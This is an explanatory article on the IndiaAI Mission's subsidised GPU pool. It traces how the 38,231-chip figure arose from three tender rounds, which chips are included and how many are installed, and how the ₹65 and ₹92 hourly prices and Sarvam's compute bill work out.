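# The IndiaAI Mission's pool of 38,000 GPUs

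## What did the minister announce, and what is the IndiaAI Mission?

The IndiaAI Mission is a five-year Indian government programme to develop artificial intelligence in the country, with a budget of ₹10,372 crore, or about $1.1 billion. Its largest part gives Indian start-ups, researchers, students and public bodies cheap access to graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips most used to train and run AI models. Private cloud companies, known as providers, keep the chips in their own data centres and rent them out through an official website, the IndiaAI compute portal. The Mission pays part of the bill, but the government does not own the chips. By March 2026 the providers had offered more than 38,000 chips to the pool.

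### The statement of 25 March 2026

On 25 March 2026, Jitin Prasada, the Minister of State (a junior minister) for Electronics and Information Technology, gave the figure of 38,000 GPUs in a written reply to a question in the Lok Sabha, the lower house of India's parliament. The state broadcaster reported the reply in News On AIR's *Total of 190 projects have been approved under India AI Mission* (2026). Written replies normally enter the record without discussion on the floor, so members cannot ask on the spot what a number means.

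The news agency IANS, which gave the fullest press account, reported that providers had "onboarded" 38,231 GPUs and that start-ups and academic users could rent them at around ₹65 per GPU per hour. It also reported that the Mission had approved 190 projects, 78 of them from government bodies, and had a total outlay of ₹10,372 crore.

The ministry's own wording is a little vaguer. NeGD's *IndiaAI Mission Expands AI Ecosystem with Affordable Compute and Startup Support*, a release on the website of the ministry's National e-Governance Division, gives no exact count or price, only "more than 38 thousand GPUs" and an "affordable rate". It adds that GPUs are "primarily manufactured in one country" without naming it; the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the leading AI chips. That remark fits the rest of what Prasada told the house, which included updates on Indian chip design and ten approved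 semiconductor plants, according to TelecomTalk's *Over 38,000 GPUs Onboarded on AI Compute Portal Under IndiaAI Mission*.

Some press reports may have combined several replies. NeGD's *Archive Press Release* (2026) lists a separate release of the same date on Indian foundation models (large AI models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks), and the IANS story covers that subject too. This does not cast doubt on the chip count, because Prasada had given parliament the same figure twelve days earlier. IANS's *India's data centre capacity jumps 4-fold since 2020 to 1,500 MW* (13 March) reports that Prasada told the Rajya Sabha, the upper house, of 38,231 GPUs spread over 14 providers and described ₹65 as an average price.

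The government had already published the number before the reply that made the news on 13 March. The Press Information Bureau's *Transforming India with AI* (2025), dated 30 December, gave the round figure of 38,000, so the pool had been about this size since at least then. The project count has changed faster since March. ANI's *IndiaAI Mission* (2026), a news agency report of 6 August, put it at 237.

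### GPUs, GPU-hours and Indian number words

An ordinary processor works through its instructions largely one after another. A GPU has thousands of small cores that work side by side, as the brokerage Angel One's *India Targets 200,000-GPU Infrastructure to Accelerate AI Mission* explains. Engineers first built GPUs to draw images, which requires doing the same calculation for millions of points on a screen. AI models need the same kind of arithmetic. A model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called parameters. To produce an answer, the computer multiplies the input by these parameters and adds up the results. Most of the multiplications don't depend on one another, so a GPU can do many of them at once.

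One chip is still far too slow to build a large model. A common rule of thumb puts the work of training at six arithmetic operations for each parameter and each token, a token being a word or piece of a word in the training text. Take a model of 10 billion parameters, modest by current standards, and 2 trillion tokens of text:

6 × 10 billion × 2 trillion = 1.2 × 10²³ operations.

An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 400 trillion operations a second in sustained training. Training this model on one H100 would take about nine and a half years. A thousand would take three and a half days if they lost no time exchanging results, though in practice they lose some. Memory is also a limit. Training usually takes about 16 bytes per parameter, or 160 gigabytes for this model, and a standard H100 has 80 gigabytes.

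The GPUs are used for both training and inference. During training, the computer repeatedly predicts the next token and adjusts the model's parameters after each batch of errors, in a run that can occupy hundreds or thousands of chips for weeks. Inference means running the finished model, which leaves the parameters unchanged. Each request takes little computation, and a small model can serve its users from a single GPU, but the requests continue for as long as the service exists. Large training runs need chips wired tightly together, usually on one site, whereas inference can be spread over many sites. The Mission also funds the two differently. According to Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups*, teams building foundation models get all their training compute free, while other work, including inference, gets a 40 per cent subsidy.

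Providers sell access by the GPU-hour, which is the use of one GPU for one hour. Outlook Business' *AI Compute In India To Cost Less Than Half Of Global Rates* calls this a standard pricing unit among cloud companies. Ten GPUs running for a hundred hours use 1,000 GPU-hours, as do a thousand GPUs running for one hour. At ₹65 per GPU-hour, either would cost ₹65,000, or about $700. The unit measures only time, so an hour on an old, slow GPU counts the same as an hour on a new one.

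In official Indian totals, "GPU" refers to AI chips in general. The pool includes chips from Intel, Amazon's cloud arm and Google as well as Nvidia and AMD, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026).

Indian documents state large numbers in lakh (100,000) and crore (10 million). ANI reports that the Mission had sanctioned 93.18 lakh GPU-hours, or 9.318 million, by August 2026. The outlay of ₹10,372 crore is ₹103.72 billion.

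The rupee closed at 92.97 to the dollar on 3 December 2026, according to Nagaland Post's *Rupee falls 2 paise to close at 92.97 against US dollar* (2026). At that rate, the Mission's budget is worth $1.12 billion and a GPU hour at ₹65 costs 70 cents. Many articles give the budget as $1.25 billion, a figure that dates from the launch, when Analytics India Magazine's *Indian Govt Endorses IndiaAI Mission with ₹10371 Crore Funding* converted the same sum at an implied rate of ₹83 to the dollar. The budget in rupees has not changed, but AI chips are imported, so a weaker rupee makes them more expensive for the companies that buy them.

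### Origin and structure of the Mission

The Union Cabinet, chaired by Prime Minister Narendra Modi, approved the Mission on 7 March 2024 with an outlay of ₹10,371.92 crore. PMINDIA's *Cabinet approves ambitious IndiaAI mission to strengthen the AI innovation ecosystem*, the announcement on the prime minister's website, names IndiaAI as the unit responsible for the work. IndiaAI is an "independent business division" of the Digital India Corporation, a not-for-profit company under the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY).

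The announcement promised computing infrastructure of "10,000 or more" GPUs, built through public-private partnership. Sharing the chips was meant to widen access, since few start-ups or university departments can buy a cluster of their own. The Press Information Bureau wrote in a February 2026 explainer that computing power had been within reach of only a few large institutions. In March 2026 K. Eswarasamy, a member of parliament, asked what the government was doing to keep AI infrastructure from ending up with a handful of big corporations. Prasada replied on 11 March, in MeitY's *इंडिया एआई मिशन का कार्यान्वयन* (2026) ("Implementation of the IndiaAI Mission"), citing an end-user policy that opens the pool to start-ups, small firms, researchers, educational institutions, students and government bodies.

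That policy governs who may use the chips, but private companies own them and rent them to the Mission. MeitY "empanels" these companies, meaning that it puts them on a list of approved providers after a tender, at agreed maximum prices. The list in the reply of 11 March had 14 companies, with data centres in Mumbai, Navi Mumbai, Hyderabad, Bengaluru, Noida and Jamnagar. The arrangement saves the state the cost of buying tens of thousands of chips that age quickly, but makes it dependent on what private firms choose to install and when.

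Compute is one of the mission's seven "pillars" and takes about 44 per cent of the budget. Some of the others have been renamed since 2024. For example, the Cabinet's "Innovation Centre" now appears in government documents as the foundation models pillar.

| Pillar | What it does |
|---|---|
| Compute | Offers approved users GPU time at a subsidised price |
| Foundation models | Supports Indian teams that build large AI models; 12 teams as of March 2026 |
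| Datasets (AIKosh) | Runs a shared library of data and models; 7,541 datasets as of February 2026 |
| Application development | Backs AI tools for fields such as health care, farming and disaster management; 30 approved |
| FutureSkills | Funds fellowships, with 13,500 planned, and sets up data and AI labs in smaller cities |
| Startup financing | Supports AI start-ups with funding and help abroad; ten joined a programme in France |
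| Safe and trusted AI | Funds research and tools on bias, privacy and auditing; 13 projects |

The pillars depend on one another. A team chosen under the foundation models pillar needs GPU time from the compute pillar and may train on data from AIKosh. A shortage of usable chips would therefore delay work under other pillars as well as the compute pillar's own applicants.

### Onboarded, installed, allocated, used

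The figure of 38,231 GPUs is nearly four times the Cabinet's 2024 target, a comparison government documents often make. But the two numbers measure slightly different things. The target was for infrastructure the Mission would build, while the later figure counts chips that providers have onboarded, which can happen well before anyone can run a program on them.

Official documents describe the status of the GPUs inconsistently. The Press Information Bureau's December 2025 backgrounder describes the same 38,000 GPUs as "deployed" in its list of key points and "onboarded" a few pages later. The Hindi text of Prasada's 11 March reply uses a verb that means "included".

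MeitY has sometimes distinguished more carefully between GPUs offered and GPUs installed. Its *Current Status of AI Hardware Infrastructure* (2025), a reply to the Rajya Sabha from February 2025, reports that bidders in the first tender had offered 18,693 GPUs, of which 14,461 were already installed. The contracts gave providers six months from their letter of intent to install the chips. Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt's IndiaAI Mission* found that two of the ten companies chosen in that round, Jio Platforms and CtrlS Datacentres, had not yet deployed any but were still within their deadline.

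Four stages therefore need separate names:

- Onboarded: a provider has committed the chip to the compute portal, at an agreed price. The chip may be running, on order or still to be bought.
- Installed: the chip is in a data centre, powered, connected and ready for work.
- Allocated: the Mission has assigned the chip, or a number of hours on it, to an approved user.
- Used: the user is running work on it.

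Each stage can involve fewer GPUs than the one before. A provider may have installed chips that no approved user has requested, and a user's allocated chips may sit idle while a team prepares its data or fixes its code. If a start-up has 100 GPUs for a month and keeps 60 busy, 100 are allocated and 60 are in use. Sanctioned GPU-hours, the measure in the ANI report, are the hours the Mission has granted, so they measure allocation and don't show how many hours users have run.

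## How was the figure of 38,231 reached, and which chips does it count?

The published results of three tender rounds, held between August 2024 and the summer of 2025, add up to 38,183 chips. Another 48, which entered the official count by July 2025 without explanation, bring the total to 38,231. In each round, private companies offered chips that they had or planned to get, and IndiaAI listed the offers it accepted, so the total depends on the tender's rules as well as on how many chips the companies had.

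### How the tender works

On 16 August 2024 IndiaAI published a "request for empanelment", inviting companies to apply to join the list of approved providers. More than 50 companies attended a preliminary meeting that month, according to IndiaAI's *MeitY Accelerates Empanelment of Agencies to Provide AI Compute and Services*, and 19 had submitted bids by the 28 November deadline. IndiaAI evaluated the technical part of each bid first and opened the financial part only if the company passed.

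Of the 19 bidders, 13 met the basic criteria and made presentations to an evaluation committee, and ten of those qualified, according to MeitY's *Union Minister of Electronics & IT, Railways and I&B announces major initiatives* (2025). IndiaAI opened their price bids on 22 January 2025, and Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister in charge of MeitY, announced the results on 30 January.

To qualify, a bidder needed at least 1,000 AI chips. The original terms also required each chip to have 40 gigabytes of memory and perform 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, a common format in AI work. Companies objected that the terms shut out smaller firms, and in September 2024 MeitY lowered the requirements to 24 gigabytes and 150 trillion operations, as Inc42, a news site on Indian start-ups, reported in *IndiaAI Mission*. Bidders could also give a bank guarantee for chips they did not yet have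 and supply them within six months of signing.

The lower memory requirement allowed providers to offer Nvidia's L4, a small chip with 24 gigabytes of memory, and Amazon's Trainium and Inferentia2, which have 32 according to the ministry's price lists. The 1,000-chip minimum seems to have influenced how many chips providers offered. Seven of the 14 providers in IndiaAI's current table list between 1,000 and 1,080.

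IndiaAI compared prices separately for each type of chip. The company that bid the lowest price, known as the L1 price, went on the list first for that type, and any other qualified bidder could join it by agreeing to charge the same. E2E Networks, a cloud company with 700 H100s to offer, bid lowest for the fastest version of the H100. Yotta Data Services, which runs a large data centre in Navi Mumbai, had offered 8,192 H100s at a higher price, so it had to match E2E's price to be listed for that version.

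The ranking also determines who gets the work. If the L1 bidder cannot fill an order, the next lowest bidder gets the chance, according to Convergence Now. Sunil Gupta, Yotta's chief executive, told CIO Insider that Yotta could offer its H100s as soon as E2E ran out.

A place on the list lasts 36 months, and the two sides can agree to extend it by another 12. It doesn't guarantee any business, so a chip's owner bears the loss if no one rents it. Rediff's *India AI Mission Invites Bids for AI Infrastructure Providers* reported that, under the tender document, IndiaAI made no offer to buy and would pay only its subsidy on services that approved users took up. In Outlook Business' *Yotta to Provide Over 9,000 GPUs in Support of India AI Mission*, Yotta says the government left the investment risk to the providers.

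This arrangement let the state list a large number of chips at little cost, but it also gave providers a reason to delay buying them until they expected demand for them. For a later round of 10,000 GPUs, MeitY will instead commit to buying five years of GPU time, according to Business Standard.

### The three rounds

| Round | Results | Chips added | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | January 2025 | 18,693 offered, later given as 18,417 | 18,417 |
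| Second | May 2025 | 15,916 | 34,333 |
| Unexplained addition | By July 2025 | 48 | 34,381 |
| Third | Summer 2025 | 3,850 | 38,231 |

The first-round figure fell and then rose again. The ten qualified companies had offered 18,693 chips, but by the deadline of 14 February 2025 they had accepted the L1 prices for only about 14,000, according to Hindustan Times' *10 Firms Set to Provide 14K GPUs*. In March Prasada gave parliament a count of 14,517 in MeitY's *Democratization of AI Infrastructure* (2025). By the end of May the ministry counted 18,417 chips from before the second round. Some companies may have accepted the L1 prices late, but the ministry's releases do not explain the increase, or why the total was still 276 short of the original offer.

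IndiaAI opened the second round on 21 February 2025. This time companies had to match or undercut the existing L1 prices. Inc42 reported that they offered about 18,000 chips. IndiaAI accepted 15,916 from seven companies, according to MeitY's *India's Common Compute Capacity Crosses 34,000 GPUs* (2025). Locuz, Vensysco and Yotta were already on the list. The four newcomers were Cyfuture, Ishan Infotech, Netmagic and Sify, all of which except Netmagic had bid unsuccessfully in the first round. A single offer from Yotta of 8,192 Nvidia B200s made up more than half of the new chips.

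The third round added 3,850 chips, far fewer than the government had hoped, and no new companies. Abhishek Singh, then IndiaAI's chief executive, said in telecomlive's *Third tender set to add 3,800 GPUs to IndiaAI GPU cluster* that 2,500 of the chips were from Sify, 1,300 from Locuz and 50 from Ishan. *India Likely to Possess 46K GPUs in a Fortnight* (Aryan, 2025) reported that officials expected the pool to reach about 46,000 by 10 June, which would have meant nearly 12,000 more chips.

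Between the second and third rounds the official total had crept up from 34,333 to 34,381, the figure that IANS reported on 24 July in *IndiaAI Mission*. Adding the third round gives the number that Prasada announced:

34,381 + 3,850 = 38,231.

The government has published the total without this breakdown, so the sum is an inference, but an exact match is unlikely to be a coincidence. The extra 48 chips probably came from Cyfuture. Inc42's *Over 17K GPUs Installed Under IndiaAI Mission* put the company's commitment at 1,184 in June 2025, and IndiaAI's current table lists 1,232, which is 48 more. Some press reports in late 2025 gave the pool as 38,183, which is the total without those 48 chips.

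### A newer count of 45,081

The current, undated table on IndiaAI's compute portal lists a larger total of 45,081 chips from the same 14 companies. Organiser's *India unveils 12 semiconductor projects worth Rs. 1.64lakh crore* (2026) used the figure of 45,000 in a headline on 29 June 2026, so the total probably rose before then.

Two changes account for all but 304 of the 6,850 additional chips. Ishan's offer of Google chips rose from 50 to 4,548, and E2E's offer of Nvidia H200s rose from 256 to 2,304. Three new companies passed the technical stage of the fourth round, according to *Nine firms clear technical stage in IndiaAI GPU tender*, but none of them appears in the table. The list of providers may have grown since, because ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026) counted 15 providers in August.

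A listing can grow quickly, as Ishan's did. In the table, Google Cloud is the service provider for the chips from both Ishan and Sify, which together list 9,056 chips, a fifth of the total. A company that resells another firm's cloud can list thousands more chips without buying any or building a data centre, though the chips still have to exist in the cloud company's network.

The website veda.ng cites a lower count of 33,099 "committed" GPUs from a report in *The Economic Times*, which was based on a letter from IndiaAI to providers. It isn't clear which of the listed chips that count leaves out.

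### Which chips are in the pool

Most of the pool consists of powerful Nvidia chips. The first round included 12,896 H100s and 1,480 H200s, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory, according to Business Standard. Together they made up 77 per cent of the chips on offer. The second round brought the B200, from Nvidia's next generation. The third brought the first 1,050 of Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), which Google designs specifically for AI. IndiaAI's table of 45,081 has the following mix:

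| Chip | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 16,496 | 37% |
| Nvidia B200 | 8,192 | 18% |
| Nvidia H200 | 7,916 | 18% |
| Google Trillium TPU | 5,548 | 12% |
| Nvidia L40S | 1,973 | 4% |
| Nvidia L4 | 1,608 | 4% |
| Nvidia A100 and chips from AMD, Intel and Amazon | 3,348 | 7% |

The H100, H200 and B200 make up 72 per cent of the chips in this table. Without the later additions from Ishan and E2E, their share is about four-fifths, which is a fair estimate of their share of the 38,231 chips that Prasada announced.

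One company, Yotta, accounts for 17,408 of the 38,231 chips, or 46 per cent, with 9,216 from the first round and 8,192 from the second. It has all the B200s, and half of the H100s in the current table. A delay at Yotta can therefore hold up a large part of the pool.

### Why the number of chips says little about computing power

The total counts every chip equally, although some are many times faster than others. The L4 is a small, low-power card that Nvidia built mainly for running finished models and processing video, while the B200 is meant for the largest training runs. The table below compares both with the H100. Its last column is based on the 10-billion-parameter model described earlier, which takes 1.2 × 10²³ operations to train, and assumes that each chip sustains about 40 per cent of its peak speed.

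| Chip | Memory | Peak 16-bit operations per second | Time to train the model on one chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| L4 | 24 GB | 121 trillion | 78 years |
| H100 (SXM version) | 80 GB | 989 trillion | 9.5 years |
| B200 | 180 GB | 2,250 trillion | 4.2 years |

One B200 can do about as much arithmetic as 19 L4s. Yotta's 8,192 B200s therefore match roughly 152,000 L4s, about four times the number of chips in the whole pool. If Yotta had offered 8,192 L4s instead, the official count would still be 38,231, but the pool would have around two-fifths less computing power.

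Differences in memory widen the gap between these chips. Training this model takes about 160 gigabytes, which fits on one B200 but would have to be split across two H100s or seven L4s. The chips would then have to exchange results constantly, and the L4 has no fast direct link for doing so. But for running a small model that is already trained, an L4 may be all a start-up needs, and a B200 would be a waste of money. IndiaAI's guide for applicants, the *Ready Reckoner for Compute Users*, suggests L4s for tasks such as translation and detecting signatures.

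Chips with the same name can differ too. The ministry takes separate bids for three versions of the H100: SXM, NVL and PCIe. In an SXM server, eight chips exchange data over very fast links. The PCIe version plugs into a standard server slot and is slower at both arithmetic and sharing data. IndiaAI recommends eight SXM chips for training models of 70 to 100 billion parameters, and eight PCIe chips for running small models and training speech recognition. The table on the portal has a single column for all H100s, so it does not show how many of the 16,496 are suitable for large training runs.

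This may partly explain a complaint from Omprakash Subbarao, who heads FSID CORE, the research and development arm of the Indian Institute of Science. He described the hardware mix as uneven and argued that a major portion of the GPUs suited inference better than training frontier models, meaning the most advanced ones (Akshita Singh, 2026, *India's AI compute race*).

The complaint looks too strong as a criticism of the chip types, since AI companies around the world have trained large models on H100s, H200s and B200s. It is more convincing as a criticism of how the chips are divided among providers. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of connected chips, and most of the companies on India's list have only one or two thousand, of several kinds. The Indian start-up Sarvam, which is building a large language model with the Mission's support, was due to get 4,096 H100s from Yotta.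 No other provider lists that many of any one Nvidia chip. Ishan has more than 4,000 TPUs, but teams used to Nvidia's software would have to adapt their code to use them.

The table also leaves out how each provider has connected its chips. A provider with 2,000 H100s on one fast network can offer a cluster for large training jobs. The same chips in 250 separate servers can handle many small jobs but would be poorly suited to a single large one.

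### How many chips are installed?

In February 2025, MeitY gave parliament the first official installation figure, 14,461 chips, which was already 77 per cent of those on offer. No company had yet joined the list, so those chips must already have been in India's private data centres or cloud networks. Much of the first round thus gave the Mission access to chips the country already had. Gupta told CIO Insider around that time that Yotta had "ready capacity of more than 10,000 GPUs" and could make much of it available to the Mission.

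The next figure dates from 16 June 2025, when IndiaAI reviewed progress with the providers. They had installed about 17,300 chips, half of the 34,333 in the pool at the time. The results varied widely between companies, according to Inc42 and its sources:

- E2E Networks had made all its chips available, and told Inc42 that it had done so from the first day.
- Yotta had installed about half of its committed chips. It expected another 2,592 H100s for Sarvam by 10 July.
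- NxtGen had installed 51 per cent and planned to finish by the end of June.
- Cyfuture, which had only just joined the list, had 80 of its 1,184 chips running and expected to need three or four more months.
- Jio Platforms had installed none. It was still buying 752 H200s and 268 of AMD's MI300X chips.
- CtrlS Datacenters had not confirmed any installations but had shown IndiaAI its purchase orders.

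Jio and CtrlS, which had until 7 August, together accounted for only about 2,000 chips, so the missing half of Yotta's order mattered more.

These details are hard to reconcile with the 14,461 chips the ministry had reported to parliament in February. If Yotta and NxtGen were each missing about half of their first-round chips, and Jio and CtrlS had none, at most about 11,300 first-round chips can have been in place in June. The two counts probably used different definitions. The February figure covered chips running on the bidders' own infrastructure, where they may have been serving other customers, while the June review also checked whether providers had connected their systems to the Mission's portal. The two figures should therefore not be read as a rise from 14,461 to 17,300.

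MeitY does not appear to have published a total for installed chips since then. Prasada's replies in March 2026 gave only the number onboarded. The number installed has very likely risen, because the deadlines for the first two rounds passed in 2025. But in late 2025 Abhishek Singh expected about 8,000 B200s to arrive in January 2026. If those were Yotta's, more than a fifth of the pool was not yet running when the government called all 38,000 chips "deployed" on 30 December.

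Yotta's own announcements are more optimistic. By late 2025 it had announced that more than 16,000 H100s were in place across its whole cloud business, twice the number it had promised the Mission, and it was installing chips of the B200's generation. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tests and ranks cloud companies, had difficulty assessing the service. Nanos, Nishball and Patel, in *Yotta*, listed it among the services they could not yet verify and hoped to include it in their next round of tests.

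## What does an hour of GPU time cost, and who pays?

Most approved users pay 60 per cent of a price set by tender, and the IndiaAI Mission pays the rest. At May 2025 prices, an H100 costs the user about ₹92, or 99 US cents, an hour. The government more often advertises ₹65 an hour, which it calls the average for the pool, but most of the chips cost more than that.

### From the tender price to the user's bill

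The charge for an hour of GPU time is based on the L1 price, the lowest bid for each type of chip. The Mission pays up to 40 per cent of the L1 price for eligible users, who pay the rest. The provider receives the full L1 price with or without the subsidy.

The table shows L1 prices from the first two tender rounds, in rupees per GPU-hour for a single chip, before the subsidy. MeitY published the prices in January 2025 and updated them in May.

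| Chip | Round | On demand | 1 month | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia L4 | January | 50 | 30 | 27 | 25 |
| | May | 45 | 29 | – | – |
| Nvidia H100 SXM | January | 170 | 149 | 139 | 130 |
| | May | 153 | 134 | – | – |
| Nvidia H200 SXM | January | 140 | 135 | 118 | 100 |
| | May | 140 | 135 | – | – |
| Nvidia B200 | May | 323 | 308 | – | – |
| AMD MI300X | January | 210 | 206 | 202 | 185 |
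| | May | 168 | 165 | 162 | 148 |

For May, MeitY gave six- and twelve-month prices only for AMD's chips and Amazon's Inferentia2.

"On demand" means renting by the hour with no commitment. A user who reserves a chip for a month or more gets a lower hourly price but normally pays for every hour of the period, including idle ones. At the January prices, reserving an H100 for six months saves money only if the user would otherwise rent it on demand for more than 82 per cent of that time. For an L4 reserved for a year, the threshold is 50 per cent.

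L1 prices depend on who bid as well as on what a chip can do. The H200 is essentially an H100 with better memory, yet it costs less because NxtGen bid ₹140 an hour for it in January, while the lowest bid for the H100 SXM, from E2E Networks, was ₹170. The H200 is also cheaper on a year's rental, at ₹100 an hour against ₹130, so a team that can get H200s has little reason to ask for H100s.

In May, Cyfuture became the lowest (L1) bidder for the H100 SXM with a bid exactly 10 per cent below E2E's in January. Its bids were also exactly 10 per cent below the January prices for the L40S, the larger A100, Intel's Gaudi 2 and AMD's MI325X, and exactly 20 per cent below for the MI300X. Cyfuture therefore seems to have based its bids on the January prices rather than on the cost of running each chip. The company had few of its chips running when IndiaAI checked in June, but the government bases its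 advertised H100 price on Cyfuture's bid.

Storage and data transfer add little to a bill. The January L1 price for fast storage was ₹1.20 per gigabyte per month, and moving data in or out was free. Storing 100 terabytes of training data for a month would cost ₹1.2 lakh, about as much as running eight H100s for four days.

### Where ₹65 and ₹92 come from

Both figures appeared in a reply that Vaishnaw gave to the Lok Sabha in July 2025. Bose (2025), in *IndiaAI Mission adds over 34,000 GPUs, backs 500+ proposals for foundation models*, reported the H100 price of ₹92, and IANS's *IndiaAI Mission* gave ₹65 as the average rate. The H100 figure is easy to check against the May price list:

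₹153 × 0.6 = ₹91.80.

The average is harder to reproduce. In February 2025 the government told parliament that the average L1 price was ₹115.85 (Ministry of Electronics and IT, *Fund of Funds to Support Development of AI Infrastructure*, 2025). A 40 per cent subsidy would reduce that to ₹69.51, but the advertised price was ₹67 when Vaishnaw launched the compute portal in March 2025 (Millennium Post, *GPUs will be available at Rs 67/hr on IndiaAI compute portal*) and ₹65 by July. Cyfuture's lower bids could account for the fall, but in October 2026 Business Standard still put the average L1 price after three rounds at nearly ₹115.

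The ministry probably calculated its average price of ₹115.85 an hour by averaging over types of chip, and perhaps over rental periods as well, so that a cheap chip with a few hundred units counted as much as the H100 with its thousands. An average over all the chips in the pool would have been higher. In the February reply, 15,120 of the 18,693 chips on offer were "high precision" GPUs with an average price of ₹150. Even if the other 3,573 chips had been free, the average over all the chips would have been ₹121.

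An average weighted by the number of chips is much higher. The H100, H200, B200, L40S and L4 make up 80 per cent of the chips in IndiaAI's current table. They average ₹179 an hour at the May on-demand prices, or about ₹108 after the subsidy, if every H100 is priced as the SXM version.

The next table splits the on-demand price of six chips between the user and the Mission, assuming the full 40 per cent subsidy. The dollar figures use the exchange rate of early December 2026.

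| Chip | L1 price | Mission pays | User pays | User pays in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L4 | ₹45 | ₹18 | ₹27 | $0.29 |
| L40S | ₹68 | ₹27 | ₹41 | $0.44 |
| H200 SXM | ₹140 | ₹56 | ₹84 | $0.90 |
| H100 SXM | ₹153 | ₹61 | ₹92 | $0.99 |
| MI300X | ₹168 | ₹67 | ₹101 | $1.09 |
| B200 | ₹323 | ₹129 | ₹194 | $2.08 |

Of these six, only the L4 and the L40S cost the user less than ₹65 an hour on demand. Intel's Gaudi 2 and the smallest Inferentia2 option are also below that price, but they are minor parts of the pool. A user can get a stronger chip for under ₹65 by committing to it for longer. For example, an H200 reserved for a year at the January price costs ₹60 an hour after the subsidy.

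Training on GPUs with a lower hourly rate can also cost more overall. The 10-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples would take about 84,000 GPU-hours to train on H100s and cost a subsidised user ₹77 lakh ($83,000). On B200s it would cost slightly less, ₹72 lakh, although each hour costs twice as much. On L4s, at ₹27 an hour, it would cost ₹1.86 crore, even if the chips could exchange data fast enough to do the job.

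The government has nevertheless continued to quote ₹65 an hour. Prasada used the figure again in the March 2026 statement, as IANS (2026) reported, and Business Standard (2026) repeated it in a July explainer. A start-up planning to train a model on H100s would need to budget about 40 per cent more for each hour on demand.

### Sarvam's bill for 4,096 GPUs

The price list can also be tested against a real order. Sarvam received its 4,096 H100s for six months. TICE News' *IndiaAI Mission Powers Sarvam’s Open Source Leap in AI*, which cites data on the IndiaAI website, put the total cost at ₹246.71 crore and the subsidy at ₹98.68 crore, which is 40 per cent. If six months means 182 days, the price per hour follows:

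4,096 GPUs × 24 hours × 182 days = 17.9 million GPU-hours

₹246.71 crore ÷ 17.9 million GPU-hours = ₹138 per GPU-hour

The lowest bid (L1) for a six-month H100 SXM rental in January 2025 was ₹139 an hour, so the Mission applied its list price to Sarvam's very large order. Yotta, which Outlook Business named as the supplier, had bid more than E2E, so it is serving Sarvam at a competitor's price.

Under the usual terms, Sarvam would have owed the remaining ₹148 crore, or about $16 million. It probably did not pay this in cash, because the Press Information Bureau's *Sarvam AI Powering a Made-in-India AI Revolution* (2026) put the "financial and compute support" for the company at ₹246.72 crore, the whole bill. This matches Outlook Business's report that teams building foundation models get a 100 per cent subsidy on their training compute.

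The state may receive shares in return for its support. Outlook Business' *Govt May Take Equity Stake In AI model Makers* reported that the Mission's call for proposals provided for grants or compute credits first and equity later, on mutually agreed terms. In June 2026 the Free Press Journal, citing *The Economic Times*, wrote that Sarvam had issued compulsorily convertible debentures to the government in return for its GPU access. These are debts that the company must eventually convert into shares instead of repaying. The government expected to own 1 to 2 per cent of Sarvam when the debentures converted during the company's $300 million funding round. An official told the newspaper that the state should capture some of the value its support creates, even though it had not made a conventional investment.

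HCLTech's purchase in the same round gives a rough check on that stake. The Indian IT services company agreed to pay ₹1,427.25 crore for 10.46 per cent of Sarvam, according to PropNewsTime. That price values the start-up at about ₹13,600 crore, at which the ₹98.68 crore subsidy would convert into 0.7 per cent of Sarvam, the remaining ₹148 crore into 1.1 per cent and the whole bill into 1.8 per cent.

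The expected stake of 1 to 2 per cent therefore fits debentures worth either the whole bill or the part that an ordinary user would have paid. Debentures worth only the subsidy would fit only if they convert at a discount to HCLTech's price, as convertible debt often does. Most likely, the Mission covered the full cost and took debentures for at least 60 per cent of it. If so, Sarvam paid no cash for the compute, but its existing shareholders pay for part of it by giving up a small share of the company.

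### How large is the discount?

In its January 2025 annex, the Ministry of Electronics and IT (MeitY) listed a "market price" beside each L1 (lowest-bid) price and calculated the discount. In February it told parliament that the discounts averaged 42 per cent across all chips and 47 per cent for the high-precision ones. These figures depend on the market prices MeitY used, some of which are hard to believe.

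The table gives two very different market prices for the H100 SXM. A single chip is listed at ₹480 an hour, so E2E's price of ₹170 is a 65 per cent discount. A server with eight of the same chips is listed at ₹11,208.48 an hour, or ₹1,401 per chip. E2E still charges ₹170 per chip, so the discount rises to 88 per cent.

The higher figure almost certainly comes from Amazon. In January 2025 Amazon's US list price for a server with eight H100s was $98.32 an hour, and 98.32 multiplied by 114 is exactly 11,208.48. Multiplying Amazon's list prices for its A100 and Trainium servers by 114 also gives the market prices in the annex. But a dollar cost about ₹86 at the time, so the benchmark was nearly a third higher than the list price of one of the more expensive cloud companies. Taxes or a reseller's charges may explain the difference, though MeitY did not mention any. The benchmark was soon out of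 date, because Amazon cut its on-demand price for H100 servers by 44 per cent in June 2025.

The bidders seem to have supplied some of the other market prices themselves. CtrlS's bid for an H100 PCIe is exactly 33.33 per cent below the market price, as are Jio's bids for servers with eight MI300Xs and servers with eight L4s, whether the customer rents by the hour or for a year. Independent market prices for three such different products would be unlikely to produce identical discounts.

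Vaishnaw used a more realistic benchmark in early 2025, when he compared the average of ₹115.85 with a world price of $2.50 to $3 per GPU-hour, according to Outlook Business. His range was close to what smaller cloud companies then charged for an H100. The Indian average, however, included much weaker chips such as the L4. Comparing H100s with H100s gives a smaller gap:

- E2E's January price of ₹170 was worth about $1.97, which is 21 to 34 per cent below Vaishnaw's world price.
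- Cyfuture's May price of ₹153 was worth about $1.77, or 29 to 41 per cent below it.
- The user's share of the May price, ₹92, was worth about $1.06, or 57 to 65 per cent below it.

Users with a full subsidy paid less than half the world price, as Vaishnaw said they would, but the tender alone did not bring the price that low. Compared with the lower end of the range, $2.50 or about ₹216, they saved ₹124 an hour. Roughly half of that came from the provider's low price and half from the subsidy.

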